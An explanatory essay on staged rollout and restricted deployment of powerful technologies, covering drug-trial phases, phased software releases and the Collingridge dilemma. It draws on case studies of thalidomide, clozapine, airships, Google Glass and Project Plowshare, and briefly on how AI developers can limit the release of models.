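# Staged rollout and restricted-domain deployment of powerful technologies

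## What staged rollout and restricted deployment mean

A staged rollout releases a technology in steps, each exposing more people or systems to it than the last, with a decision between steps on whether to continue. Restricted deployment limits who may use a technology, where they may use it, or for what purpose. Such a limit may last a week or as long as the product exists. Drug regulators and software companies use both practices, and developers of AI models have adopted them.

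Drug testing shows the whole pattern. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people, and must submit animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. The drug then goes through three phases of trials before approval and a fourth after it. In the table below, the numbers of people in the first three phases come from a federal rule, the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. The durations, the rates of progress and the size of phase 4 come from the FDA's public guide, *Step 3*, and the purpose of phase 4 comes from Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases*.

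| Phase | People | Length | What the researchers want to find out | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Several months | What the body does with the drug, how much it tolerates, side effects as the dose rises | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether the drug seems to work against a particular disease; common short-term side effects | About 33% |
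| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what doctors should be told | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand, after approval | Varies | More about safety, effectiveness and best use | – |

A gate is the decision point between two stages, together with the evidence needed to pass it. At the first gate, the FDA has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if, for instance, the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the company has supplied too little information about the dangers. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments meant to improve the trial. Once trials are under way, the company must report serious side effects, and before it applies to sell the drug, it needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. The rule allows phases to overlap.

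The numbers rise in this order so that exposure (the amount of use during which harm could occur, counted here in people and doses) grows only as results come in. A few dozen volunteers are enough to show what a dose does to nearly everyone who takes it, but far too few to show anything rare. Phase 3 studies are larger and longer, and the FDA expects them to be more likely to show the rare or slow side effects that earlier phases missed. This order is inherently unfair to the first volunteers, who take the drug when people know least about it.

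### Four kinds of limit

In a Phase 1 drug trial, researchers give the drug to a few people they have chosen, observe them closely, and raise the dose gradually. Developers can apply each of these controls separately when they release a technology.

The simplest way to restrict a rollout is to limit how many people are exposed. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes how any iPhone app developer can do this. The new version goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% on the following days, and to all of them on the seventh. The developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days in total. Apple picks the early users at random and does not tell them. The schedule slows exposure but does not cap it, because anyone can still download the new version manually.

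A developer can instead limit who the users are, which is called restricted access. The Android Developers Blog (2018) described a typical week for an app with 100,000 users, in which the company's own testers get the new version on Monday and, if they approve it, all employees get it on Tuesday. Employees are easy to reach and presumably put up with faults, but they are less like the general public than a random 1% of users would be.

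A third kind of limit, the restricted domain, controls where a technology may be used or for which tasks, whoever the user is. For example, a forklift truck may be used in a warehouse but not on the high street, however skilled its driver.

The last kind changes what the technology can do. An electric bicycle whose motor cuts out above a set speed can be made available to anyone and ridden on most roads, because the bicycle's own capabilities are limited.

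Distinguishing the four kinds of limit is useful because people evade them in different ways, and whoever sets a limit has to know which to guard against. An authorised user can share a password, a driver can take a forklift onto a public road, and an owner can disable the speed limiter with a screwdriver.

### Stages and standing restrictions

Apple's schedule is a staged rollout because it ends in general release after a week. Other limits have no planned end, and the restricted version is the product. Drug approval involves both kinds of limit. It completes the sequence of trials that leads to sale, but phase 3 also supplies the basis for the drug's label, which officially states what the drug is for and how doctors should use it. The label remains in force while the drug is on sale. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects when companies first sold it, later returned to the market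 under much tighter conditions with no planned end.

Staged rollout and restricted deployment can look identical from the outside for years. The useful test is whether anyone has specified what evidence would justify lifting the limit. A company that calls its release "gradual" but has set no condition for widening it has a standing restriction, even if it didn't intend one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

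Releasing a product slowly costs money and keeps it from people who would benefit. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic reason for doing it anyway in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its social effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see those effects, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

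Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the design of cars and the rules for their use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is hard. Collingridge called this growing difficulty of change entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so altering it means altering them too. People also come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that a widely used technology acquires constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

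Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless for a really new technology, and looked instead for ways to keep change cheap. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning that if one turns out to be wrong, people find the mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it takes little time or money. Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge took as warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

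Staging applies the same idea to the release itself. While only 1% of users have an update, a rollback (returning them to the earlier version, or withdrawing the product) is easy, and nobody has rebuilt their business around the new features. What happens to those users also provides evidence that no forecast can. If all goes well, people learn about the technology's effects before it becomes hard to change. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, presents this as the alternative to anticipating effects in advance. Under this approach, society introduces a technology gradually, monitors its effects, and uses the findings to improve both the technology and the way it enters society. He traces the approach to the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred small social experiments to revolutionary change, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom,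 who thought policymakers with limited information could do little better than proceed in small steps and learn from error.

Van de Poel sets sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly, several of which describe a staged rollout. Its organisers should first exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then contain the risks, scale up deliberately, remain able and willing to stop, and avoid locking society in to one technology. Other conditions protect the people exposed, who should know that they are part of an experiment and be able to leave it. The people in Apple's random sample don't know they are part of one. That hardly matters for a pedometer, but it would matter more for a pedestrian crossing in front of an experimental driverless car. Van de Poel doubts that individual consent could work in such cases, because it is hard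 to identify everyone affected and requiring consent would give each of them a veto. He asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body instead.

Whether staging escapes the dilemma is debatable. Croy objects to Collingridge that corrigibility costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it, since the mistakes might be trivial or rare. He adds that a less flexible path may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure. This seems right, and it counts against any rule that every technology should be released as slowly as possible. It counts less against staging, because a small first stage also helps developers learn how bad the mistakes are likely to be, and so how much caution the next stage deserves. Croy comes close to this view himself, concluding that prediction comes in degrees and improves with trial and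 error.

A more serious limit is time, because staging works only if the harm shows up during a stage. Van de Poel points out that the world has more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations but very little of storing their waste, which has to be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. No practicable first stage would last long enough to show whether the waste can be stored safely for that long.

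The dilemma is also less severe than its strongest version suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds many risks that governments managed well. In most cases the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion, so regulators could anticipate the harm. Controls still tended to come late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and the article counts this as a success only because the environment could withstand the delay. The record is worse where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is so loosely defined that it is hard to decide what rules should cover. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group, and for such cases it recommends adopting controls early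 and designing them so that regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn.

### Learning and preparing

So far, the purpose of going slowly has been to learn about the technology. Smith (2019) describes doing this with his step-counting app, Pedometer++. He had changed how the app counts steps, and no amount of testing could assure him that the new method was right. He used Apple's phased release so that he could adjust the update while it was still reaching users.

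The other purpose is to give everyone else time to prepare. Here the developer may already know quite well what the technology does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an existing AI capability without limiting how far it spreads. If criminals can use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, a company can train its staff to recognise them and limit who can open sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues class staged release separately because it acts on the spread itself, but slowing the spread gives people more time to adapt. That time is limited, because competitors soon develop similar models. The paper cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another firm claimed to offer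 the same performance for a tenth of that.

The two purposes, learning and preparation, can require opposite choices about a release. To learn, a developer needs people to use the technology, preferably people who resemble the eventual public, and this stage ends when the developer has the answer. Preparation requires keeping the capability out of the wrong hands while particular people do particular work, such as repairing software. It ends when they finish or when somebody else releases an equivalent. Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave defenders of software early access to a powerful model, is mainly an example of preparation. Such a release can succeed even if the developer learns very little from it, but it can also run for months without achieving anything if the people who were meant to prepare do not.

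How far an AI developer can stage or restrict deployment also depends on whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights, the learned parameters that determine the model's behavior. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over a network. The developer can therefore monitor and filter requests, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and small teams can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Releasing the weights only to a chosen group is an unreliable compromise. Meta made the weights of its Llama model available to researchers on request, and a week later they were on the open internet.

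## How a technology that failed in its first use finds a narrower one

Most restrictions on a new product come before anyone knows how dangerous it is, but sometimes they come after. The product goes on general sale, does serious harm, leaves the market, and returns years later for a much smaller group of people. The product itself may not have changed, since it can be enough to change who uses it or what checks surround its use.

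### Why a small group can gain where a large one loses

Suppose 10,000 people take a new sleeping pill. It relieves mild insomnia in 9,500 of them, giving each one extra day of good health a year. The other 500 have a painful disease that the pill happens to relieve, and each gains 50 days. In both groups, one user in a hundred loses 500 days to an injury caused by the pill, so the expected loss from injury is 5 days per user.

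| | Mild insomnia | Painful disease | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Benefit per user (days) | 1 | 50 | 3.45 |
| Expected harm per user (days) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Net value per user (days) | −4 | +45 | −1.55 |
| Net value for the group (days) | −38,000 | +22,500 | −15,500 |

A regulator who looks only at the last column will ban the pill. Looking at each column separately would let the regulator restrict the pill to the 500 instead, turning a loss of 15,500 days into a gain of 22,500.

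For any group, the net value per user is N = B − pL(1 − s) − c, where B is the benefit, p is the chance of the harm, L is the size of the harm, s is the share of it that a safeguard prevents, and c is the safeguard's burden on each user. Choosing a different group changes B and may change p. Adding a safeguard raises both s and c. Suppose a regular blood test would prevent 90% of the injuries, and its trouble and expense would be as bad for each user as losing one day a year. The people with the painful disease would then gain 48.5 days each. The insomniacs would still lose half a day, so the restriction should stay. If the burden of the test fell to a fifth of a day, the insomniacs would gain slightly too, and there would no longer be a case for keeping the pill from them.

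The same arithmetic shows roughly how well a restriction has to work. Without the blood test, each insomniac who gets hold of the pill loses 4 days on average, so it would take 5,625 of them to cancel the gain to the 500. That margin is comfortable, but it would be much thinner if the disease were rarer or the injury worse. The sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. An adult patient may accept a risk to herself for her own benefit, but thalidomide helped the patient sleep and injured her child.

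### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, tests showed that the drug sedated animals and that even high doses killed hardly any of them. The company extrapolated these results to people. Its leaflets recommended the drug to pregnant women and for complaints ranging from anxiety to tuberculosis. Sales began in 1957 and spread to 46 countries. In Britain, sellers presented it as a harmless substitute for barbiturates, older sedatives that could kill in overdose.

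At the end of 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, suggested that thalidomide was causing an outbreak of birth defects, mainly missing or shortened limbs. Germany and several other countries took it off the market in 1961 and 1962. By then about 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The drug's benefit had always been modest, since other sedatives existed, while its harm was enormous and nobody had looked for it.

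The United States never approved thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, delayed it because she worried about nerve damage in adults and thought the safety evidence was too thin, according to *Keeping Myeloma in Check*. Her caution protected Americans from a harm she had no evidence of when she first objected.

Before Congress tightened the law in 1962, American companies could hand out an unapproved drug for "investigational" use without the FDA's permission. The firm that hoped to sell thalidomide sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Many of the doctors kept poor records, so officials later had trouble tracing who had taken the drug. At least 17 children with thalidomide injuries were born in the United States, some of them to mothers who had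 obtained the drug abroad. Although access was officially restricted, the company neither limited exposure nor learned much from it. The application that companies must now make before testing a drug in people dates from the 1962 reform.

Jacob Sheskin, a doctor treating leprosy in Jerusalem, discovered thalidomide's second use by accident. In 1964 he gave the drug to a patient who could not sleep and who also had erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), a complication of leprosy that causes fever and painful lumps in the skin. *Unrealized potential of drug repositioning in Europe during COVID-19 and beyond* reports that the skin eruption disappeared within 48 hours. Trials confirmed the effect, and the World Health Organization supported the drug's return for treating ENL. Thalidomide stayed available for trials and for patients with no good alternative, and by 1989 doctors had also found it useful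 for mouth ulcers and wasting in people with HIV.

The FDA approved thalidomide for ENL in 1998 under the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.). Nobody could prescribe, dispense or receive the drug without first enrolling in this registry. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) sets out the main rules. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control and test negative for pregnancy before starting. They then took a test every week for the first four weeks and every four weeks after that. Each prescription expired after seven days. Men had to use condoms, because the drug may pass into semen. The manufacturer surveyed patients on whether they followed the rules, and promised to change the programme if compliance was poor.

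A registry of this kind works because patients have to keep coming back for more of the drug. Under S.T.E.P.S., a patient who missed a pregnancy test could not get tablets, whereas a warning on a label depends on somebody reading it and acting on it.

The rules governed how people took the drug but not which diseases it could treat, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. In 1994 researchers had found that thalidomide stops new blood vessels from growing in the corneas of rabbits. Tumours need new blood vessels, so doctors at the University of Arkansas tried it on 84 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, most of whom had relapsed after intensive treatment. About a third improved. Myeloma soon accounted for most of the drug's American use, and on 25 May 2006 the FDA approved it for that disease, in combination with the steroid dexamethasone.

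Between September 1998 and the end of 2004 the programme registered about 124,000 patients, 43% of them women. Very few of the women appear to have become pregnant, partly because of the registry and partly because myeloma mainly affects people too old to have children. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, better shows what such programmes achieve with younger patients. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* finds between 3.5 and 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany, despite a long-standing prevention programme, and cites a similar range for the United States. In French studies the figure is below 1 per 1,000. Some pregnancies evidently still occur under prevention programmes, and how many depends on the country or on how researchers count.

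Thalidomide did more harm in Brazil, where leprosy is much more common. A Latin American monitoring project found 34 children with thalidomide injuries born in South America between the 1960s and the 1990s, long after the danger was widely known. Of these, 33 were in Brazil, and most of their mothers were taking the drug for leprosy, according to *Teratogens*. In a later case, a pregnant woman took tablets that a doctor had prescribed for her mother's myeloma. The drug is safest for patients like her mother, but a registry can control only the person who collects the tablets.

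### Clozapine

Doctors in Europe began using clozapine to treat schizophrenia in the early 1970s. The older drugs tended to cause tremor and stiffness like those of Parkinson's disease, but clozapine largely did not. In 1975, soon after doctors in Finland began prescribing it, some of their patients developed agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of infection-fighting white blood cells. *Efficacy and safety of clozapine in psychotic disorders* gives 17 cases among 2,660 patients. Other accounts give 13 cases but the same number of deaths, eight. Sandoz, the drug's Swiss maker, withdrew it from many markets.

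Gilbert Honigfeld ran clozapine's American development for Sandoz. In Statecraft's *How to Treat Schizophrenia*, an interview he gave at 88, he recalls that the company stopped its American trial with 151 of a planned 300 patients enrolled. The general opinion was that the drug was too toxic to develop. But some patients were already doing well on it after everything else had failed, and their doctors begged the company not to take it away. Sandoz agreed to keep supplying it on compassionate grounds, and between 1976 and 1981 the number of these patients grew.

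Meanwhile the company's Swiss staff were collecting reports of the blood disorder from around the world, which showed that it was manageable. White cells usually fell gradually, over several weeks, so blood tests could detect the problem before an infection set in. No patients died when doctors caught it this way and stopped the drug at once, but as many as half died when doctors discovered it only after an infection. Clozapine had seemed to kill people unpredictably in 1975, but by 1981 the danger was known to have a detectable early warning, and Honigfeld heard informally that the FDA might accept a dangerous drug if its benefit was exceptional and its harm controllable.

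The agency turned down a first application but asked for a trial in patients whom the existing drugs did not help. Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues (1988) report that trial in *Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic*. They took 319 hospital patients who had failed to improve on at least three courses of other drugs in five years and had not functioned well at any time in that period. To confirm that standard treatment did not help these patients, they gave 305 of them a high dose of haloperidol, a standard drug, for six weeks, and dropped the five who improved enough to count as responders. They then randomly assigned 268 patients to six weeks of clozapine or of chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic. Neither patients nor staff knew who was getting which. Because a lack of stiffness might have revealed which patients were on clozapine, the chlorpromazine patients also took a medicine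 that suppresses stiffness.

The researchers had set criteria for response in advance, and 30% of the clozapine patients met them, compared with 4% of those on chlorpromazine. The trial also limited patients' exposure to the drug. Most cases of agranulocytosis had appeared between the sixth and eighteenth weeks of treatment, and six weeks was long enough to tell whether a patient was benefiting, so only those who had clearly improved continued taking clozapine into the dangerous period. No one in the trial developed the disorder, which was reassuring but not surprising, given that 126 people took the drug for six weeks.

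Honigfeld disliked the FDA's conditions at the time. He had wanted to test ordinary patients and restrict the drug afterwards through its label, and he thought that choosing such hard cases would bias the trial against clozapine. It probably helped clozapine instead, because many ordinary patients would have improved on chlorpromazine, making the difference between the drugs smaller. An earlier European trial had found that clozapine's advantage was greatest among the sickest patients.

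With these figures, we can redo the sleeping pill calculation for a real drug. If 1,000 treatment-resistant patients take clozapine instead of chlorpromazine, about 260 more will respond. Between 10 and 20 will develop agranulocytosis, and if doctors find it late, perhaps 5 to 10 will die. That trade is at least arguable for people with no other hope of relief, but it is a terrible one for someone who does well on another drug and would mainly gain relief from tremor. Blood tests lower the risk for both groups by catching agranulocytosis earlier.

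The FDA approved clozapine in September 1989 only for treatment-resistant patients, on condition that the company set up a system to protect them. Honigfeld asked what system would be good enough and says the agency would not specify, so the company designed the most thorough one it could. Its rule was "no blood, no drug". Pharmacists could dispense only one week's supply at a time, and only after seeing a current white cell count. Patients whose count dropped too far had to stop taking the drug permanently, and a central database prevented them from starting again with another doctor.

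*Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) reviewed the first five years. Of 99,502 patients, 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it. At the earlier rate of at least 1%, there would have been about 995 cases. Mild falls in white cells were as common as before, at just under 3%, which suggests that the drug was still as harmful to the blood and that the tests were stopping mild cases from becoming severe. Doctors carried out 97% of the required tests, compared with an estimated 30% to 45% in the 1970s.

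This evidence is good but has some weaknesses. The drug's manufacturer ran the registry and funded the review, and the comparison is with patients from an earlier period rather than a control group. The review's estimate that "up to 149" people would otherwise have died is also puzzling, because it is based on a death rate of 20%, and 20% of 995 is 199. Even so, 12 deaths in nearly 100,000 patients is so far below these figures that the registry very probably saved lives.

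The system also imposed a burden that grew harder to justify over the years. Honigfeld says Sandoz never meant the first version to be permanent, but he suspects the company lost interest in improving it because cheaper copies of the drug were about to take most of its sales. The FDA allowed testing every two weeks after six months of treatment and, later, every month after a year, but it went no further. In 2021 it added a monthly form for every outpatient and ended the automated eligibility checks that pharmacies had been using. Throughout, the risk to long-term patients was very small. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports that agranulocytosis there is about 70 times rarer in the third year of treatment than in the first.

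Clozapine also appears to reduce suicide, so some patients may well have died because the programme's paperwork kept them off it. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, and on 13 June it formally removed it. The FDA (2025) explained that doctors now understand the risk far better than in 1989 and that the programme could obstruct treatment. It still recommends the blood tests. The agency hoped to keep most of the protection while removing most of the obstruction to treatment. Whether that works depends on how many doctors keep testing now that pharmacists no longer ask for the result.

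The effect on prescribing is uncertain so far. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new prescriptions did not jump when the rules changed, but it rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 patients per month by April 2026. The average number of new prescriptions fell slightly, from 154 to 140 a month, but the rate rose because the number of patients in the data who could have started the drug fell faster. About 7% of the patients were on clozapine, compared with 6% before, and Preusch and colleagues put the share who might need it at 20% to 30%, so the registry was evidently only one of the obstacles.

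### Airships and Google Glass

A technology can also fail at first because it is unsuited to the job, without injuring the public. *False-Failed Innovation* (Wilmoth, 1999) describes how this happened to the airship. In 1912 German airships were carrying dozens of passengers at a time on a regular service, while an aeroplane could carry two people for perhaps an hour. During the First World War, the German army and navy used airships to bomb England. The crews flew high and at night to avoid the guns, so they could hardly hit anything, and the hydrogen that kept the airships up burned when they were hit. The army gave up on airships in 1917.

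Passenger travel went better for a while. Wilmoth thinks airships were best at carrying people and cargo over long distances, but by the time they did this well, aeroplanes were overtaking them. The *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, just as American flying boats were becoming able to cross the Atlantic. No restriction could have saved the passenger airship, because its benefit disappeared once people could travel faster by aeroplane.

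Airships eventually proved better suited to patrolling the sea. The German navy was short of cruisers and used airships as scouts because they were cheaper and quicker to build, with what Wilmoth calls limited success. The version that lasted longer was the blimp, a small airship with no rigid frame, which the United States Navy used to escort convoys in the Second World War. A blimp could stay up all day and fly as slowly as the ships below. Its slowness would have been fatal over London, but few enemy fighters ever reached the waters it patrolled, and submarines shot down only one. Convoys with a blimp overhead lost very few ships, though not only because of the blimps, since most of them arrived after the worst sinkings off the American coast in 1942. The navy kept them until the early 1960s.

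Google Glass was a small display and camera worn like glasses. In 2013 Google sold it for $1,500 to chosen early users, whom it called Explorers. This staged rollout was quite careful, and it quickly revealed the main fault, which was that people nearby could not tell whether the wearer was filming them. Bars banned the device, people gave wearers a rude nickname, and in January 2015 Google stopped selling it to consumers.

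About two years after Google stopped selling Glass to consumers, it reappeared as a tool for factories and warehouses. A worker wiring a machine needs both hands, and saves time if the instructions are in front of her eyes. AGCO, a maker of farm machinery, reported that assembling some complicated products took about a quarter less time. The figure is AGCO's own and covers jobs it had picked as suitable, but some time saving is believable. The objection to filming was also weaker, because an employer can decide where the camera is allowed and tell everyone in the building. Employees may dislike being filmed as much as people in bars did, but they are less free to object.

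Google ended sales of the factory version in March 2023, with little explanation. A product with a narrow use has to make money as well as work, and a few thousand factories are a small market for a company used to selling to billions of people. Clozapine was in nearly the same position, because Sandoz knew that a drug for treatment-resistant patients would have limited sales. Honigfeld supposes that Sandoz went ahead because it had already spent so much and some revenue was better than none.

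### Project Plowshare and the failures nobody writes about

In 1957 the United States Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its scientists hoped to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. They carried out 27 tests, beginning in 1961. One in Nevada in 1962 made a crater about 100 metres deep and nearly 400 metres wide, and spread fallout across several states. The commission dropped a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska after the Inupiat people who lived nearby and biologists who had studied the site opposed it. Three explosions under New Mexico and Colorado did release gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to pipe it into homes. The project ended in 1977.

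It is hard to find a group for whom the benefits of civilian nuclear explosions would have outweighed the harms. Ordinary explosives and drilling could do most of the same work, so the extra benefit was small, and the fallout reached people who gained nothing. Rules could not confine fallout to a site the way a registry can stop a pharmacist from handing over tablets. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred such explosions and did find a few niches for them, such as sealing gas wells that had been on fire for months or years. The benefit there was large, the sites were remote, and the government did not need the consent of people living nearby, but it still stopped the explosions in 1988.

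Plowshare is well known because it was spectacular, but most failures leave much less of a trace. The stories of thalidomide and clozapine are therefore a misleading guide to the odds that a failed product will find a second use. MIT Technology Review's *The Top Technology Failures of 2014* (2014) remarks that many technologies, perhaps most, do not succeed. Writers on second uses choose the products that had one, which leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. A fair estimate would follow every failed product from the day it failed.

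Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The following year a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that it could go back on sale, but Merck never brought it back. Many patients had liked Vioxx because it was easier on the stomach, but they had other painkillers to turn to.

The bias also hides missed uses. If nobody tries a failed product on a small group it would have helped, nobody records the loss. Honigfeld thought in 1976 that he was finished with clozapine, apart from the patients already taking it. If Sandoz had refused those patients' doctors, clozapine would now be remembered, if at all, for eight deaths in Finland. So a given failure is less likely to have a hidden use than the famous cases suggest, but people have probably missed more uses than anyone can count.

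### What the successful returns have in common

With so few cases, any common pattern is only a reasonable guess. The new patients for clozapine and thalidomide stood to gain a great deal and had little else to try, a condition Vioxx did not meet. Doctors also knew what injury to look for and how to test for the danger. Clozapine was easier to manage because a falling white cell count gives warning while the patient can still recover. A positive pregnancy test comes after the embryo has been exposed to thalidomide, so the thalidomide programme had to rely much more on patients' behaviour.

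Pharmacists could also enforce the limits on both drugs, because patients needed a new supply every few days or weeks and a pharmacist could refuse it. A factory owner had similar control over workers' use of Google Glass, but a bar owner had no such control over a customer wearing it. Enforcement has drawbacks, however. Clozapine's registry remained in force long after its benefit to most patients had dwindled.

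Finally, someone was still allowed to experiment with the technology. Sheskin still had thalidomide three years after the scandal, and a few American doctors could get clozapine while their colleagues thought it had no future. In Wilmoth's military example, American airmen set aside refuelling in flight during the 1930s because newer aircraft could fly far enough without it. Alan Cobham's company in Britain kept working on the method, and when the US Air Force needed to reach the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, it bought his equipment.

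The freedom to experiment also allowed doctors to give thalidomide to 20,000 Americans before the FDA had approved it. Like clozapine, it was unproven when doctors tried it on patients. But the doctors who kept clozapine in use gave it to a few people who had run out of alternatives, and monitored their blood. Many of the doctors with thalidomide samples gave them to people who only wanted help sleeping, and could not later identify the recipients.

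## When trial and error is a workable way to learn

A rule allowing doctors to prescribe only drugs already proved safe would have kept clozapine from the patients whom nothing else helped. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that such rules make people less safe as well as denying them benefits.

Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with risk. Under trial and error, people try something, accept small dangers and correct what goes wrong. Under "trial without error", nobody may introduce a technology until its backers have solved the problems it will create. Nobody can meet that standard for anything really new, because people learn about many of a technology's faults by using it. In practice, the rule keeps new technologies out and leaves everyone with the dangers of the old ones, even though it sounds safer than trial and error.

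Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. From the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are not poisonous. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies, describes CFCs as much safer refrigerants than the alternatives. A ban on unproven refrigerants would have kept the more dangerous gases in people's kitchens.

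Precaution also uses money that could buy more safety elsewhere. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that highway safety programmes cost about $140,000 per life saved, while hydrogen recombiners, a safety device for nuclear reactors, cost $3 billion. At those rates, the money that saves one life through recombiners would save about 21,000 on the roads. The estimates are rough, and road programmes would cost more per life at that scale, but even if the ratio were a hundred times too high, recombiners would still cost about 200 times as much per life saved.

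The Delaney Clause in American food law came close to requiring trial without error by forbidding any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however weak the effect or small the dose. As chemists learned to measure smaller traces, they could find something objectionable in almost any food. Regulators rarely applied the clause.

Wildavsky used "anticipation" to mean trying to foresee and prevent particular dangers. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, quotes him describing it as "a mode of control by a central mind". He usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and do better afterwards. A flood wall protects a town against one predicted danger, whereas a good hospital and savings help it recover from a flood, a fire or something nobody thought of.

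He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. This exception is important because society cannot recover from a harm that destroys its means of recovery. His general case for resilience is persuasive, but it does not determine which technologies are exceptions.

Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to change is another way to make errors bearable. According to Genus and Stirling, later writers often reduce it to watching for errors and fixing them, but he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong. For example, a country building many small power stations can stop if demand grows more slowly than expected, whereas a half-built large station is of little use.

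### Starting cautiously

Morone and Woodhouse found a surprisingly intelligent process in the US regulation of risky technologies, where they had expected failure. No regulator had followed the process completely, but Morone and Woodhouse set out its ideal form. In that form, regulators begin by assuming the worst and limiting the damage that an error could do. They then deliberately test the most serious dangers, monitor the technology in use, and relax or tighten the rules depending on whether the danger looks smaller or larger than they feared.

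Staged or restricted deployment is a middle course between Wildavsky's two approaches. The regulator has to keep errors small while people are still learning, but does not have to foresee every error or wait for proof of safety. The burden of proof starts with whoever wants to use the technology and can shift as evidence accumulates.

The book's most useful idea is that people can create the conditions for trial and error where they do not exist. If errors would be too severe, regulators can contain them. If too many causes affect the result, a pilot programme can control some of them. If results come too slowly, people can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods of enriching uranium in parallel because it did not have time to wait for one to fail before starting another.

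### Five conditions

Morone and Woodhouse argue that for ordinary trial and error to work well, people must be able to bear the consequences of an error and must get understandable feedback fairly promptly. Feedback can fail in several ways, so this section divides these two conditions into five. The examples in the table all come from their book.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | Before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another reactor had a similar problem, but the report was apparently lost in a mass of other data |
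| People survive it | A reactor core melts and the building around it does not hold |
| They can trace it to its cause | A police force changes its tactics and crime falls, but the reason may be the economy or the weather |
| They can correct it in time | Greenhouse gases already in the air go on warming the planet after people act |
| It teaches them about the next step | American utilities run reactors of many designs, so a lesson from one may not apply to another |

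The harm a fault causes depends on how many people use the product and how long the fault takes to fix. Suppose a product injures one user in a hundred each year. It has 1,000 users in its first year, and the number doubles annually. If its makers find, trace and correct the fault within one year, it injures about 10 people. If they take five years, it injures about 310 over 31,000 user-years of exposure. Holding the number of users at 1,000 would keep the five-year total to about 50. A staged rollout can therefore limit the harm from slow learning, provided the first 1,000 users are enough to reveal the fault.

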